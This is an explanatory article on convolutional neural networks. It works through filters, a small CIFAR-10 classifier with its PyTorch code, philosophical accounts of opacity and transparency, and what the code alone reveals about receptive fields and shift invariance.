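# Convolutional neural networks: understanding the learned function and the software that runs it

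## How a convolutional network is built from code and trained weights

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a machine-learning model that processes an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. Engineers use CNNs to sort photographs into categories and to locate objects in a scene. Researchers had CNNs that could read characters in the 1990s, but the models only came into wide use from 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a CNN with about 60 million adjustable numbers in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and beat the best earlier systems. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), describes CNNs as dominant in computer vision until about 2020. Transformers, a design from language processing, have since become dominant.

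Programmers write the structure of a CNN as ordinary source code. An automatic procedure called training then sets the weights, which are the numbers inside that structure. A programmer may understand every line of the code and still be unable to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Philosophers call this gap in knowledge opacity. Locating the gap requires knowing something about the network's parts and which of them a person wrote.

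### A filter worked by hand

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, or kernel, which is a small grid of weights. The 3×3 filter below is for a greyscale image in which 0 is black and 1 is white.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The program lays this grid over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. If the columns of the patch are 0, 0, 1, the right-hand edge is bright and each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, for a total of 3. A uniform patch of any brightness gives 0, because the −1s and the 1s cancel. A patch with columns 1, 0, 0 gives −3. A high total therefore marks a place where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right.

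The program then moves the grid along by one pixel and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The results form a new image, called a channel or feature map, and each value in it is an activation. Programmers usually surround the original image with a border of zeros, called zero padding, to keep the output as wide as the input. With this padding, if every row of a six-pixel-wide image reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, then every row of the channel except the top and bottom ones reads 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, −3. The two 3s mark the edge, while the −3 is an artefact of the padding, which puts black pixels next to the white ones on the right-hand side.

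Next, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, or ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The row becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, and the −3 from the patch with columns 1, 0, 0 would become 0. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so without a step like this, a stack of many layers could compute only what a single layer could.

The program then applies max pooling, which cuts the channel into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, halving the width and height. The row becomes 0, 3, 0. Pooling has no weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, say that it makes the output invariant to small shifts of the image, but the invariance is only partial. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the pooled row changes to 0, 3, 3.

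Strictly speaking, the operation in a CNN is cross-correlation. A true convolution, as defined in signal processing, flips the grid before multiplying, which would turn the 3 into −3. Dumoulin and Visin note that the distinction is unimportant once training sets the weights, since training can arrive at the flipped grid just as easily.

### A classifier with 127,318 weights

The other parts are easiest to describe on a complete network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained several small CNNs to test whether a language model can tell from the weights alone what a network classifies. The running example is one of these CNNs. It takes a 32×32-pixel colour image from CIFAR-10, a public collection with ten categories such as airplane, cat and truck, and returns a score for each category.

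A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue, and a filter extends through all the channels of its input. A 3×3 filter in the first layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and a bias, which the program adds to every sum. The first layer has 16 such filters and produces 16 channels. The second has 32 filters, each spanning all 16 channels, and the third has 64 filters, each spanning 32 channels. ReLU and max pooling follow each convolution, and the pooling shrinks the channels from 32×32 to 16×16, then 8×8, then 4×4.

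*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that a convolutional layer needs few weights because each output depends only on a local patch of the input and the layer applies the same filters at every position. The first layer of the example has 448 weights. A layer that produced the same 16,384 numbers with a separate weight for every pair of input and output would need about 50 million. Later layers can still detect larger features because pooling brings distant pixels closer together. One position in the third convolution depends on an 18×18 patch of the original image, compared with 7×7 for three 3×3 convolutions without pooling.

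After pooling, batch normalisation rescales each channel. During training the program processes images in batches. It takes the mean and the variance of a channel over the current batch, and computes

y = scale × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + shift,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale and the shift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method and found that it let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. In use, a dependence on the batch would be a nuisance, since the scores for one picture would vary with the pictures that happened to accompany it. Once training ends, the program therefore switches to a fixed mean and variance for each channel, and the whole step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per activation. Ioffe and Szegedy placed it before the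 ReLU. In the running example it comes after the pooling, so the channels that pass to the next layer can contain negative numbers again.

The third block outputs 64 channels of 4×4, or 1,024 numbers. The program puts them in one list and passes them to a dense layer, also called fully connected. This layer has 100 units, each with its own weight for each of the 1,024 numbers. Another ReLU follows. A final dense layer turns the 100 results into the ten output scores, or logits. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten, so that they add up to 1.

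The weights, including biases and the scales and shifts of batch normalisation, add up as follows.

| Layer | Output | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 channels, 32×32 | 16 × (3×3×3 + 1) | 448 |
| Second convolution | 32 channels, 16×16 | 32 × (16×3×3 + 1) | 4,640 |
| Third convolution | 64 channels, 8×8 | 64 × (32×3×3 + 1) | 18,496 |
| Batch normalisation, all three | same as its input | 2 × (16 + 32 + 64) | 224 |
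| Dense layer | 100 numbers | 1,024 × 100 + 100 | 102,500 |
| Output layer | 10 scores | 100 × 10 + 10 | 1,010 |
| Total | | | 127,318 |

Batch normalisation also uses fixed means and variances, another 224 numbers that the program records during training but does not adjust by gradient. The dense layer holds four fifths of all the weights. The convolutions hold less than a fifth but account for about 96 percent of the 2.9 million multiplications that one image requires, because the program applies each filter at every position.

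The code is far smaller. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, a definition that follows Ahmed's formulas takes twenty lines:

```python
class Net(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.conv1 = nn.Conv2d(3, 16, 3, padding=1)
        self.bn1 = nn.BatchNorm2d(16)
        self.conv2 = nn.Conv2d(16, 32, 3, padding=1)
        self.bn2 = nn.BatchNorm2d(32)
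        self.conv3 = nn.Conv2d(32, 64, 3, padding=1)
        self.bn3 = nn.BatchNorm2d(64)
        self.pool = nn.MaxPool2d(2, 2)
        self.fc1 = nn.Linear(64 * 4 * 4, 100)
        self.drop = nn.Dropout(0.3)
        self.fc2 = nn.Linear(100, 10)

    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.bn1(self.pool(F.relu(self.conv1(x))))
        x = self.bn2(self.pool(F.relu(self.conv2(x))))
        x = self.bn3(self.pool(F.relu(self.conv3(x))))
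        x = torch.flatten(x, 1)
        x = self.drop(F.relu(self.fc1(x)))
        return self.fc2(x)
```

The upper half of the listing defines the layers and their sizes, and the lower half gives the order in which data passes through them. Dropout sets a random 30 percent of the dense layer's results to zero during training, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any single result. The listing takes up less than a kilobyte, while the weights take up about half a megabyte at PyTorch's usual four bytes per number.

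### How training sets the weights

Training begins with random weights, so the network's scores are useless at first. For each training image, the program compares the scores with the correct category and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1, which a network assigns when it spreads its probability evenly over ten categories, gives a loss of about 2.3.

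The program then works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. It does so by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and passes it back through the layers one at a time. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient over the batch.

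This procedure is gradient descent. PyTorch's tutorial *Training a Classifier* (2017) trains a still smaller CNN on the same ten categories. The core of the procedure takes five lines, which clear the old gradients, run the network, compute the loss, compute the gradients, and update the weights. Over two passes through the training images, the printed average loss falls from 2.171 to 1.307. The whole program, including the code that loads the data and defines the network, is a few dozen lines long.

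For the running example, Ahmed used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. One pass through the 45,000 training images takes 352 updates, and the program could make up to 100 passes. It kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on 5,000 images held back for that purpose. The network correctly classified 82.36 percent of 10,000 other images used for testing, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

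In this procedure, no one decides what a filter should detect. Li and colleagues observe that first-layer filters often come to detect oriented edges, as the grid above does, or opposing colours, and that filters in deeper layers are harder to visualise. None of the twenty lines refers to edges, and all of them would be the same if training had produced entirely different filters.

### Four things people call "the network"

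When someone claims to understand a network, or to have published one, the word may refer to any of four things.

The *training code* builds the layers, feeds in the images and adjusts the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) defines it as the code that specifies the architecture and runs the optimisation. Once training ends, classifying a new picture doesn't require the optimisation part.

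The *inference code* runs the finished network. It prepares the image, loads the weights and applies the layers in order. Small omissions in this code change the results, even when the weights are the same. Inkawhich (2018) warns in the PyTorch guide *Saving and Loading Models* that a programmer must switch dropout and batch normalisation to evaluation mode before running the network, or the results will be inconsistent.

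The *weights* are a file of numbers. In the format that Inkawhich recommends, the file pairs each layer's name with its array of numbers and contains none of the code in the listing above. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how completely developers release their models, treats weights as data and advises developers to keep them in a separate file from the architecture, under a different kind of licence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that nobody can run a model with the weights alone. Anyone who also has the architecture can run the trained model at very low cost.

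The *learned function* is the mapping from every possible input image to the ten scores. The inference code and weights together determine it completely, but no file could list it because there are too many possible images. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes about 10 to the power of 7,398 different images. The test accuracy of 82.36 percent was measured on 10,000 of them.

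Organisations that define these terms draw the boundaries differently. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition counts the architecture, weights and inference code as parts of an "AI model". *The Model Openness Framework* requires only the architecture, the final weights and some documentation for its "Open Model" grade, and requires the inference code only at the next grade up. A claim that a model is open, or that someone has inspected it, is therefore hard to assess until the speaker says which parts they mean.

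The learned function also differs from the *learned algorithm*, the intermediate steps the network uses to compute that function. The function determines which scores each picture gets, but not whether the network reaches a high score for "cat" by detecting ears and whiskers, fur texture, or the sofa in the background.

### Two senses of "implementation"

Writers use "implement" for both software and learned algorithms, so the two are easy to confuse. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* describes how libraries "implement" convolution. Loops that slide the filter along pixel by pixel follow the definition literally but run slowly on modern hardware. Many libraries instead copy each patch of the image into a column of a large table and multiply that table by the filters in a single operation. In the first layer of the running example, the table has 1,024 columns of 27 numbers,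 and one matrix multiplication with the 16 filters produces all 16 channels before the program adds the biases. The software implements arithmetic here, and the loops and the table are two ways of doing it.

In *Deep Learning*, a survey of the philosophical issues, the philosopher Cameron Buckner writes of a "decision function implemented by a neural network". Here the weights are the implementation. They carry out a procedure for telling the ten categories apart, which training produced and no programmer wrote down. A person can understand either the code or the weights without understanding the other. For example, an engineer who has written a fast matrix multiplication need not know anything about the filters it multiplies.

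In the hand-worked filter, the software implements nine multiplications and a sum, and the nine weights implement a detector for vertical edges. The filter still detects vertical edges if an engineer swaps one correct library for another. Rotating the grid of weights, so that the −1s are in the top row and the 1s are in the bottom row, makes the filter detect horizontal edges without any change to the software.

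## What it means for a network or its software to be opaque

Opacity is a lack of knowledge, so calling a network opaque is vague unless the speaker says who lacks the knowledge and what it concerns. The most frequently cited definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who applied it to computer simulations. According to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if human limits make that knowledge impossible to obtain. By this definition, a program can be opaque to its users but transparent to the engineer who wrote it.

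People in different roles also want to know different things about a model. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe the philosopher Carlos Zednik's proposal that a model's creator typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while someone affected by a decision is more likely to ask why the model produced that result.

Software can be opaque because a company keeps its code secret or because a user doesn't know how to read it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets these cases aside and considers what can remain opaque to skilled people who build and use a system. She divides the knowledge they might lack into three forms, which she calls functional, structural and run transparency.

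### Creel's three forms of transparency

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that take it from input to output. People can lack it even for code they wrote by hand. Climate models, for example, combine separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Over the years, programmers add patches, called kludges, that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory. The model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm that the patches have changed. People can also lack functional transparency in machine learning, where a program can develop its algorithm without a programmer. Creel notes that they may then know the class of algorithm without knowing the algorithm itself.

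*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and in many ways, so a person may know the algorithm without knowing how a particular program carries it out. For Creel, structural transparency requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, not just being able to read it. For a large program, that may take a diagram of its parts and their interactions.

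*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel's hardware example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the measurements. Nobody could find such an error by studying the algorithm or the code. In a CNN, a flipped bit could change the sign of a weight, which the usual number format stores in one bit. If the bottom-right weight of the edge filter changed from 1 to −1 in this way, the filter would return 1 instead of 3 for a patch with a bright right-hand column.

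Run transparency also covers problems with the data. Some courts use software that predicts from a person's prior arrests whether they will offend again. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that difference, and reading the code alone won't reveal it. Creel also includes a case in which researchers used images generated with a trained network to discover that its training photographs of dumbbells tended to include an arm.

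A learning system complicates the scheme because it contains at least two algorithms, as Creel points out in a footnote. One adjusts the weights, and the other is the resulting procedure for classifying images. She applies "functional transparency" to both and encourages others to subdivide her categories where that helps. Her scheme applies to the CNN with 127,318 weights as follows.

| Form of transparency | Training procedure | Trained network |
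|---|---|---|
| Functional: which algorithm it is | Clear: gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with Adam's step sizes | Clear for the arithmetic of the layers, obscure for the way the network tells cats from dogs |
| Structural: how the code realises the algorithm | Clear: short code, apart from the library beneath it | Clear for the arithmetic; philosophers disagree about the rest |
| Run: what happened on one occasion | Requires a record of the starting weights, the order of the images and the machine | Requires the image, the weights as loaded and the machine |

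This CNN has clear software but an opaque learned function. Its twenty lines of code contain no if-statements, so every image passes through the same layers in the same order, and a reader can follow each step. The difference between the scores for a cat and a truck comes from the weights, which are not in the code.

The opposite combination occurs in scientific computing. An integral, the area under a curve, is simple and well understood, and a Python programmer can compute one by calling a ready-made function. Creel notes that these functions accept many types of data but may not treat them as the programmer expects. The function then returns a number, but it has done a different calculation from the one the programmer intended. Rereading their own code does little to help the programmer, because the cause is in code that someone else wrote.

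Such errors can persist in popular software. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model on two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors that the rest of the field had missed. The library that computes the edge filter could also contain unnoticed errors, even though anyone can work out the filter's correct output by hand. Still, not knowing how a library works internally is often harmless. Beisbart and Räz cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can use a program well without knowing how it carries out a known task, such as calculating a factorial.

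### Whether one form brings the others

Creel holds that each form can exist without the other two, though earlier philosophers had assumed otherwise. On her reading, Humphreys thought that breaking a simulation into acceptable modular steps would also give an explicit account of its algorithm. Creel replies that breaking a program into steps is too easy to guarantee such an account. One can always trace the path a program takes, and much modern code is already divided into functions with known tasks. A person could have every step and still not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributes to the result.

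A person may be unable to follow even the trace of a long program. A computer-aided proof can involve thousands of cases, and checking them line by line could take longer than a human lifetime. Humphreys attributes opacity partly to the speed of computers, but Creel doubts that speed matters. The simplest calculation on a modern computer also runs too fast to follow, yet a person can understand it immediately afterwards.

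A person can know an algorithm without knowing the code, since many different programs can implement the same algorithm. A person can also know both and still be unable to inspect the run. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1977 to prove the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The program took over a month to check 1,834 cases. Appel and Haken knew the algorithm and how the code implemented it, but no one could survey the whole computation.

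The weakest part of Creel's claim is that someone can have structural transparency without functional transparency. She defines structural transparency as knowledge of how the code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing which algorithm it is. Her claim seems to rely on a less demanding notion than the one she defines. If a complete trace of the code were enough for structural transparency, someone could plainly have it without functional transparency.

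### Where other distinctions draw the line

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed an earlier division that covers the model and its training but has no category for the software. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. The CNN in the table fails this test because one image requires 2.9 million multiplications, which would take a person nearly three years at ten seconds each and eight hours a day. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits restrict the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. He also stresses that size can matter more than the type of model, so a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

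Creel objects that working through one input does not make a whole model transparent. In some programs, a person might be able to trace only the path that immediately produces an error message. For the CNN, a person would need three years of arithmetic to compute the ten scores for one picture.

Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree, for instance, might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The edge filter meets this definition because the purpose of its two columns of −1s and 1s is easy to see. Nobody has such an explanation for each of the 102,400 weights that connect the CNN's last block of channels to its dense layer. Lipton also warns that intuitive explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending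 on whether the model also includes age and immunodeficiency.

His remaining category, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton finds no comparable guarantee for deep learning and concludes that it lacks algorithmic transparency. Duede and Davey call the same kind of training transparent, and point out that students in a first course often have to write their own backpropagation code. These views are compatible, because a student can know exactly how the program updates the weights and still be unable to predict where thousands of updates will lead.

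In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) define *learning opacity* as a failure to understand how the weights develop during training, which persists even for people with full access to the process. They contrast it with *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the trained network encodes.

Anders Søgaard similarly distinguishes *training-opacity* from *inference-opacity*. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how its training data led to its weights. It is inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. On his account, either can occur without the other. A network with two weights would be easy to understand, but if the program shuffled the training images and kept no record of the order, nobody could reconstruct how each image had changed the weights.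 A model might also consist of a million simple frequencies that anyone could recalculate from the data, yet be too large for a person to understand.

Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. Other writers interpret the "how" in different ways. Stein and Raidl quote Boge as referring to the way a network "automatically alters the instantiated function in response to data", which places it in training. Greif takes it to mean how the model operates. Interpretations of the "what" differ less. Beisbart and Räz give the example of not knowing which features a network picks up on when it classifies images. Someone who discovered that a CNN recognises cats by the texture of their fur would have reduced this kind of opacity. They would still not know the steps by which the layers detect the texture and turn it into a score, so the network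 would remain functionally opaque in Creel's sense.

Humphreys has more recently described deep networks as *representationally opaque*. Beisbart and Räz explain that the networks' representations are implicit and distributed, so people cannot scrutinize them explicitly. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that modelling work that machine-learning systems have taken over from people can also be opaque.

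The main categories line up roughly as follows.

| Author | Training | Trained network | Software and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creel | Functional transparency of the learning algorithm | Functional transparency of the learned algorithm | Structural and run transparency |
| Lipton | Algorithmic transparency | Simulatability, decomposability | No category |
| Boge | Opacity of how it learns | Opacity of what it learned | No category |
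| Søgaard | Training-opacity | Inference-opacity | No category |
| Stein and Raidl | Learning opacity | Prediction opacity | No category |

Writers also use "algorithmic transparency" to mean different things. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes the term from a framework it credits partly to Lipton, but applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Duede and Davey call a system "algorithmically transparent" when it has what Creel calls functional transparency. If the CNN's owner published its code and weights, the network would be transparent according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Lipton would still call its training opaque, and Duede and Davey would call the trained network opaque.

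### The dispute over tracing the weights

Creel writes that a person who had a neural network's weights and a new image could trace the response of every unit through the layers and so predict the classification. In this sense, she argues, it is possible to know how the code instantiates the algorithm, at least for smaller networks. But the person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed, and so would lack functional transparency.

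*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every neural network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. But it is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies Creel's categories and reaches a harsher conclusion. He argues that nobody can know which algorithm a trained network implements, because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. He concludes that the network also lacks structural transparency, since it is unclear how the weights realise what the network has learned. Duede attributes this view to Creel, although her remark about tracing is more generous. Duede and Davey make the inference explicit, calling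 trained networks opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus, at the structural level, as well". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) goes further and treats it as unclear whether the weights implement high-level rules at all.

None of these works denies that a trace is possible. Duede accepts that deep networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because anyone with access can inspect every weight. Duede and Davey call this kind of transparency numerically trivial and explain why by comparing networks with the Four Colour program. At any point, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which map the computer was considering and how far the check had got, because the program worked through the cases as they would have themselves. If a mathematician instead trained a neural network to judge whether the same maps can be coloured, an observer might be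 able to say which map the network was processing, but not how it was evaluating that map. Appel and Haken's computation was also far too long to check by hand, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

The disagreement arises partly from two senses of "implementation": software carries out arithmetic, and weights carry out a learned procedure. Creel defines structural transparency in terms of code, and a trace does show how the code carries out the arithmetic of the layers. *Contextual Trust* (2023) also reads her as applying structural transparency to the source code, and suggests that pseudocode for the inference procedure, or a paper explaining how training works, might provide functional transparency. By those standards, the CNN is both structurally and functionally transparent.

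Duede is concerned with how the weights implement a classification procedure, which the source code does little to explain. A trace would list every multiplication that contributed to a picture's score for "cat", but it would not identify any group of them as detecting an ear. Creel's claim about the software is therefore compatible with Duede's claim about the weights.

Creel's three forms of transparency draw on the same concepts from computing as the work of David Marr, who studied vision and distinguished three levels at which to analyse a system: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives Python code running on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand as examples of implementation. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's algorithmic level and run transparency to his implementation level, which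 leaves structural transparency without a corresponding level. A network's weights are also hard to assign to a single level, because the software stores and multiplies them like any other data, but they also determine what procedure the network follows. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

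For ordinary programs, Creel treats not knowing how much each step contributed to the result as a source of structural opacity, but for neural networks she treats not knowing how much each unit contributed as a lack of functional transparency. If she had applied her standard for programs to networks, she would have agreed with Duede that a trained network is also structurally opaque.

Duede's argument also has a gap. Training produces the algorithm without a programmer, which explains why nobody knows the algorithm when training ends, but does not show that nobody could work it out afterwards from the weights. Researchers also cannot tell from the definitions whether a given network follows high-level rules at all, so they have to examine the network.

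## What the source code tells a reader about the trained network

A reader who has the twenty-line listing of the running example, but not its weights, can prove some things about the trained network. The listing determines which pixels can affect each unit and, to some extent, how the responses change when the image moves. These properties hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot change them, and a reader cannot use them to tell a network that recognises cats from one with random weights.

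### How large a patch each unit sees

The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers form a single chain:

width = 1 + the sum over all layers of (k − 1) × (the product of the strides of all earlier layers).

Here k is the width of a layer's filter or pooling window, and the stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. The weights do not appear in the formula. In the running example, each convolution has k = 3 and a stride of 1, and each pooling step has k = 2 and a stride of 2. The first convolution adds 2 and the first pooling adds 1. The second convolution adds 4, because the pooling before it has doubled the distance between neighbouring positions. The remaining layers add 2, 8 and 4, bringing the width to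 22.

Each of the 16 positions in the final 4×4 channels depends on a patch of at most 22×22 pixels. The padding determines where the patch lies. For the top-left position, seven rows and seven columns of the patch fall outside the image, leaving the 15×15 pixels in the top-left corner. Training cannot make this position respond to a whisker in the bottom-right corner.

The guarantee is weaker for large networks. Araujo, Norris and Sim calculate a width of 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, the width is 483, and for Inception-ResNet-v2 it is 3,039. These networks usually take images 224 to 299 pixels wide, so the formula rules out few or no pixels in the two deeper ones.

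Pixels inside the receptive field also differ in influence. If two layers of three-wide filters process a single row of pixels, a unit in the upper layer depends on five pixels. The middle pixel reaches it through three lower units, its neighbours through two each, and the outermost through one each. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by how much a unit changes when a pixel changes slightly. They proved for simplified networks that influence falls away from the centre in a bell-shaped curve. The region with appreciable influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

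The source code sets a network's theoretical receptive field, and the trained weights determine how much of that area the network uses. One network trained on CIFAR-10 had a theoretical receptive field 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. The region of pixels with appreciable influence grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. In a network that labels street scenes, the region grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, out of a possible 505.

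### What happens when the image moves

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) calls a function *shift-equivariant* if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, or F(shift(X)) = shift(F(X)), and *shift-invariant* if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged, or F(shift(X)) = F(X). Equivariance suits a channel, which records where something is, while invariance suits the score for "cat", which shouldn't change when the cat moves to the left.

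Convolution is equivariant because the program uses the same weights at every position. In one dimension, the response at position t is

y(t) = Σ w(j) × x(t + j),

where w(j) are the weights and x the pixels. If the image moves d pixels to the right, the pixel now at t + j is the one that was at t + j − d. The new response is therefore Σ w(j) × x(t + j − d), which is y(t − d), the old response moved by d. This works for any weights. ReLU and, once training has ended, batch normalisation treat all positions in a channel alike, so they preserve the property. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, stress that this holds only for whole pixels. If an object moves by half a pixel, the camera records different values, and the proof no longer applies.

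Pooling breaks equivariance even for shifts by whole pixels. Under max pooling in pairs, [1,0,0,0] and [0,1,0,0] both give [1,0], while [0,0,1,0] gives [0,1]. The first one-pixel shift doesn't change the output, and the second moves it by a whole position. Pooling can also destroy a pattern. In Zhang's example, [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] gives [0,1,0,1], but shifting the input by one pixel, with wraparound, gives [1,1,1,1]. A two-pixel shift moves the output by exactly one position. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) proves that a convolution that skips positions is likewise equivariant only to shifts by multiples of its stride.

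The listing guarantees that, away from the borders, each pooling step in the running example doubles the size of the shift that carries over exactly.

| After this layer | Patch that can affect one position | Shifts that carry over exactly |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3 | Any whole number of pixels |
| First pooling | 4×4 | Multiples of 2 |
| Second convolution | 8×8 | Multiples of 2 |
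| Second pooling | 10×10 | Multiples of 4 |
| Third convolution | 18×18 | Multiples of 4 |
| Third pooling | 22×22 | Multiples of 8 |
| Dense layer | Whole image | No guarantee |

Zero padding also breaks equivariance at the borders. The edge filter turned the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, −3. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, −3. The two 3s move with the edge, but the −3 stays at the border. A filter with the opposite signs would produce a 3 there, which would pass through the ReLU unchanged and mark the right-hand side of the image for later layers.

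A network can use the effects of the image's edges to locate an object. For example, a filter with weights 0, 0, 1 copies the pixel on its right. It turns [0,0,0,1] into [0,0,1,0], but it turns [1,0,0,0] into all zeros, because the response would fall outside the image. The maximum over the row is therefore 1 for an object at the right end and 0 for one at the left end. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5×5 filter, zero padding and a maximum over all positions to tell whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. It classified every image correctly, though the patches were identical. A ResNet-18 could still do the task when the scene had a black border 128 pixels wide, which is more than the distance from the centre of a 224-pixel image to its edge (112 pixels).

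Standard networks also learn about position without being trained to. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues froze two trained image classifiers and trained a small add-on to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their activations. On photographs, the predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the add-on saw only the image. The add-on also succeeded with completely black images, which contain no clues about position. The researchers identify zero padding as the main source of the information.

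*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives two conditions under which a network's scores stay exactly the same when the image shifts by any multiple of the product of the strides, which would be 8 in the running example. The padding must wrap around from one side of the image to the other, and the network must pool each channel over all its positions before any dense layer. The listing meets neither condition, because `padding=1` adds zeros by default and `nn.Linear(64 * 4 * 4, 100)` gives every position its own weights. A reader can therefore tell from the code that the network is not guaranteed to recognise a cat after it moves.

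Experiments are needed to find how often shifting a picture changes the category a network assigns to it. Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with wrap-around padding, so that the borders had no effect. Two randomly shifted copies of a picture received the same category 88.1 percent of the time. When the training images also included shifted copies, agreement rose to 96.6 percent with the same architecture. Without shifted training images, blurring each channel before discarding positions raised agreement to as high as 98.1 percent.

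Borders matter even in a network without max pooling. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a small CIFAR-10 network that averages each channel over all positions. The network's prediction stayed the same in 85 percent of tests that shifted the image by one pixel. The paper attributes the failures to the borders, but each shift also replaced some pixels with zeros, so some failures may have occurred because part of the image was lost.

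In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced the dense layers of VGG-16 with an average over positions and one small dense layer. The average loss of accuracy under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.06, and to 0.05 in a version that also used averages from earlier layers. Their tests contradict their description of the modified network as invariant by construction. In a simple network with averaging, accuracy rose and fell as the image moved, peaking at multiples of the pooling width, as expected from the arithmetic of pooling.

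### Lillicrap and Kording's case for studying the code

None of these properties explains how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that people should not expect a short explanation of this, and should try to understand the code instead.

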